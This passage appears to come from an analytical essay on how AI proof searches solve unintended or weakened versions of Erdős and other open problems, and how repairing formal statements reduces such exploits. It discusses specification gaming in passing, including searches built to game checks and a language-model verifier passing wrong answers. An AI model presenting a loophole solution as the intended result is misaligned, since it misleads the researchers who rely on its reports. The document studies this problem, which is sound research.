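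The bound counts every candidate in the space, so it holds for any search, including one that has access to the checks and is designed to game them. The number of checks needed therefore doesn't depend on the strength of the search, and it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the space. Long and Rinard found a much lower ratio for PHP, the program with by far the largest test suite, which is qualitatively consistent with this result, although those tests weren't drawn at random.

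The bound doesn't cover candidates that are wrong only on rare inputs, such as the program that computes the maximum everywhere except on (42, 42). It also applies only if someone knows the right answer to each check. Knowing the answer is easy for the maximum of two numbers but much harder for a mathematical conjecture, where a check of the formal statement might be an easy special case that someone proves to make sure the definitions behave as expected.

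### Answers to the wrong question

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed over a thousand problems, many of them in a sentence or two. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on the Erdős Problems website and marks each as open or solved. Since late 2025, researchers have used this collection to test AI systems. The collection is also a useful test of the argument about ratios because many of the problems are loosely stated, and experts can compare an accepted solution with what Erdős probably meant.

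The largest count comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025, they gave the 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent built on the Gemini model. Aletheia wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and checked them with a language model, which passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

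| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) were exploits in the broad sense, a ratio of nearly 4 exploits to 1 intended answer. Of the 13 intended answers, 8 repeated or cited solutions already in the literature, and 3 of the other 5 solved only part of a problem.

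Feng and colleagues trace the 50 to several causes. Usually a technical term had more than one valid meaning, and Aletheia chose the wrong one. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to two different ways of combining sequences. The website defines its terms, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those definitions. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition or copied something wrongly, which made the problem too easy. Many of the resulting solutions were trivial, but for problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a problem that took real work, and outside experts then told the team that it was the wrong one. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but his wording was flawed.

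The 79% figure probably overstates how often the website's own text allows an exploit, because a model that had the definitions would have misread fewer problems. It also comes from prose proofs. The verifier was a language model that passed 137 wrong answers, so the 63 are comparable to the output of a sound verifier only because humans graded the answers. And because there was one answer per problem, 79% is a share across problems and doesn't measure the ratio within any one of them, such as how many exploits problem 75 has for each intended solution.

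A share across problems also depends on how difficult the intended problems are. *Formal Conjectures*, an open repository that Google DeepMind maintains, contains thousands of mathematical statements written in Lean, including many Erdős problems. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes it, an audit of 100 of its statements found 14 that did not match their source. Seven of those were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and only three made the claim weaker, so at most about 3% of the statements risked an exploit. (The audit covered mostly solved problems and simple supporting statements, and the paper calls 14 a lower bound.)

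Even so small a share can dominate what a search returns. Suppose that 3 of 100 open problems have a weakened statement, which a system proves 60% of the time, and that it proves the other 97 only 1% of the time. On average it proves 1.8 weakened statements and about one faithful one, so exploits make up 65% of its results. If a stronger system proves every weakened statement and 20% of the faithful ones, exploits make up 13%. The statements are the same in both cases, and the share falls because the stronger system has more faithful problems within its reach while the weakened ones were nearly used up from the start. (The success rates are invented.)

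### Statements that people repaired

A missing condition makes Erdős Problem 728 trivial. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If a equals n, the gap is b and both products are n!·b!, so the divisibility holds however large b is. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains that requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, for some fixed ε above zero, excludes solutions like these.

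On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of one version. GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an informal argument, which Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, turned into a Lean proof. The website's wording was vague, and participants on its forum agreed that this version was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the version the forum had settled on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of that too. The new theorem includes the restriction on a and b, and for any two chosen multiples of log n, it gives infinitely many examples in which the gap lies between them. The loose problem therefore had trivial solutions, and the same tools could also solve the repaired one. Sothanaphan does not say whether the first proof relied on one of the easy families, so the case doesn't show that the AI took the trivial route.

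Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove a Lean statement of problem 124 from the *Formal Conjectures* repository that mistakenly included an extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis can let in proofs that fail for the intended problem, because a proof only has to cover cases where the hypothesis holds. But Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis, so it also proved the statement without it. Deleting the hypothesis therefore ruled out no known solution, and b was 0 for the only solution found.

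Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, report two repairs that depended on the meaning of the word "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the proportion of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. If there is no limit, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density and an upper density, the lowest and highest levels to which the proportion keeps returning. A claim that a set has positive natural density can therefore fail just because the proportion never settles.

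The formal statements of problems 125 and 741(i) used natural density, and the researchers' agent settled both. The wording then changed to lower density for 125 and upper density for 741(i), and the agent solved the new versions too. For 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits in base 3 and base 4, it proved that the lower density is zero.

The same team worked on problem 57 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for functions with real values. Green then told the researchers that he had meant complex values. The agent could not solve that version at first, but a numerical search produced a possible counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked.

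In four of these cases (728, 125, 741(i) and Green's 57), an AI system solved the repaired problem soon after the original. These cases don't show that repaired problems are usually easy, because researchers are more likely to write about the ones AI then solved. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised statements for their 50, and none of those are among their 13 successes.

### Formal statements and what they settled

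Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems that the repository then contained. Lean checked the proofs, so the verifier was much more reliable than Aletheia's. The agent proved or disproved nine statements, and after each one, experts on the team checked that the statement captured the original conjecture. In a later analysis, a simple version of the agent also solved all nine, but it cost more on the hardest problems. (The researchers tried it only on the nine that the full version had already solved, so it may be weaker on the rest.)

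The repository divides some problems into parts and includes variants, so one problem can account for several statements. Adamczewski and Bloom went through the list in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found that the nine statements cover seven problems.

| Problem | What the agent settled | Status of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | the problem as posed | solved |
| 26 | a weaker variant, which it disproved (a stronger result) | solved |
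| 741 | both parts, with "density" in part (i) read as upper density | marked solved, lower-density reading open |
| 12 | two of three parts | open |
| 138 | a variant that Erdős also posed | open |

Four of the seven problems were unambiguously settled. The results on problems 12 and 138 are not exploits of the Lean statements, because those statements match what the people who wrote them intended. Still, someone who read only that an AI had solved nine Erdős problems would get the wrong impression. Whether a result counts as an exploit here depends on whether we judge it against the purpose of the formal statement or against the original problem.

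For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a harder test with more careful statements. Bloom chose 65 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. These became 68 Lean statements. Fifty came from the *Formal Conjectures* repository, and an automatic translator produced the other 18, each of which Bloom reviewed. If a problem was not well posed, he chose the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one.

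Five models each had one attempt at every statement, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, disproving problem 74 and proving problem 126. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. The researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra many more times, often with larger budgets.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded |
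|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |

All these attempts together cost more than $220,000. Of the 63 other statements, the model tried 56 between two and five times without success.

Adamczewski and Bloom treat all five results as solutions to the intended problems. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, and the question is whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The model found sets in which the largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n, which directly shows that the answer is no.

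The later experiment had no exploits in five results, while Aletheia had 50 in 63. This is consistent with careful statements lowering the ratio, but the later sample is small. If the true share of exploits were 45%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in five. The comparison also can't separate the effect of careful statements from the many other differences between the experiments. Aletheia wrote prose, lacked the definitions and attempted every open problem, while the later models wrote Lean proofs of selected statements, and GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model.

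### Do easy exploits run out?

Suppose an author repairs a specification by repeatedly removing the exploit that the search proposes most often. If each exploit has half the search weight of the one before, every repair halves the total weight of the exploits. Ten repairs then reduce a ratio of 1,024 to 1, and each new exploit takes about twice as many attempts to find as the last. If a thousand exploits instead have equal weights, ten repairs remove only 1% of the total. Real repairs often remove many exploits at once, as the test on (1, 1) does, so they can reduce the ratio more than either calculation suggests.

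The *Formal Conjectures* repository has gone through something like this process. Its maintainers regularly run automated provers on the statements, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find mistakes in the statements. Contributors have fixed 291 such mistakes, about 83% of which arose when someone wrote the Lean version, rather than from gaps or errors in the original text. The maintainers also send corrections to Bloom, who adjusts the wording on his website. Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial takes certain values infinitely often, and several attempts to write it in Lean showed that it needed extra conditions.

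*FrontierMath Erdős* suggests that such work can remove the easy exploits. If one of its 68 statements had a loophole as simple as a = n in problem 728, at least one of the five models would probably have found it, since such a loophole takes only a few lines to prove. Four of the five models found nothing in 272 attempts. But Bloom also selected from problems that had stayed open through months of attempts by AI systems, so many statements with easy loopholes had presumably already been solved or corrected. This kind of selection improves a collection without repairing anything in it, as Tan's filtering of weak Dafny tasks did.

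Harder exploits could well remain. Aletheia's solution to problem 75 was a substantial proof of the wrong statement, and a quick check of trivial cases would not have caught the error. People discover most flaws when somebody proves something, so a flaw that only a difficult proof can exploit stays hidden until a system is strong enough to find that proof. Of the 68 statements, 63 have no accepted solution, and we don't yet know whether the first proof of each will be the intended one. A stronger search can therefore raise the number of known exploits by finding proofs of statements that everyone believed were sound.

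The share of exploits may rise or fall with search effort, depending on where the exploits are. Rao and colleagues found that mathematics answers that took more attempts were more often wrong, because their verifier could accept a wrong answer to any problem. With formal statements, the verifier is sound, so exploits exist only where a statement is flawed. If flawed statements are also easier, a search should settle them early, and later results, which take more effort, should contain fewer exploits.

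One could test this on the data set from *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026). Language models attempted 492 conjectures about integer sequences, which Tsoukalas and colleagues had automatically translated into Lean. The best model resolved 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues' own agent had resolved 44. The fraction resolved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending.

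People reviewed the 44 and found no mistranslations. Adamczewski did not review the statements again, but thinks it likely that some are mistranslated and that those are easier to resolve. A separate proof checker later rejected the model's solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. If a mathematician compared all 147 statements with their sources, the flawed ones should be concentrated among those with the cheapest solutions.
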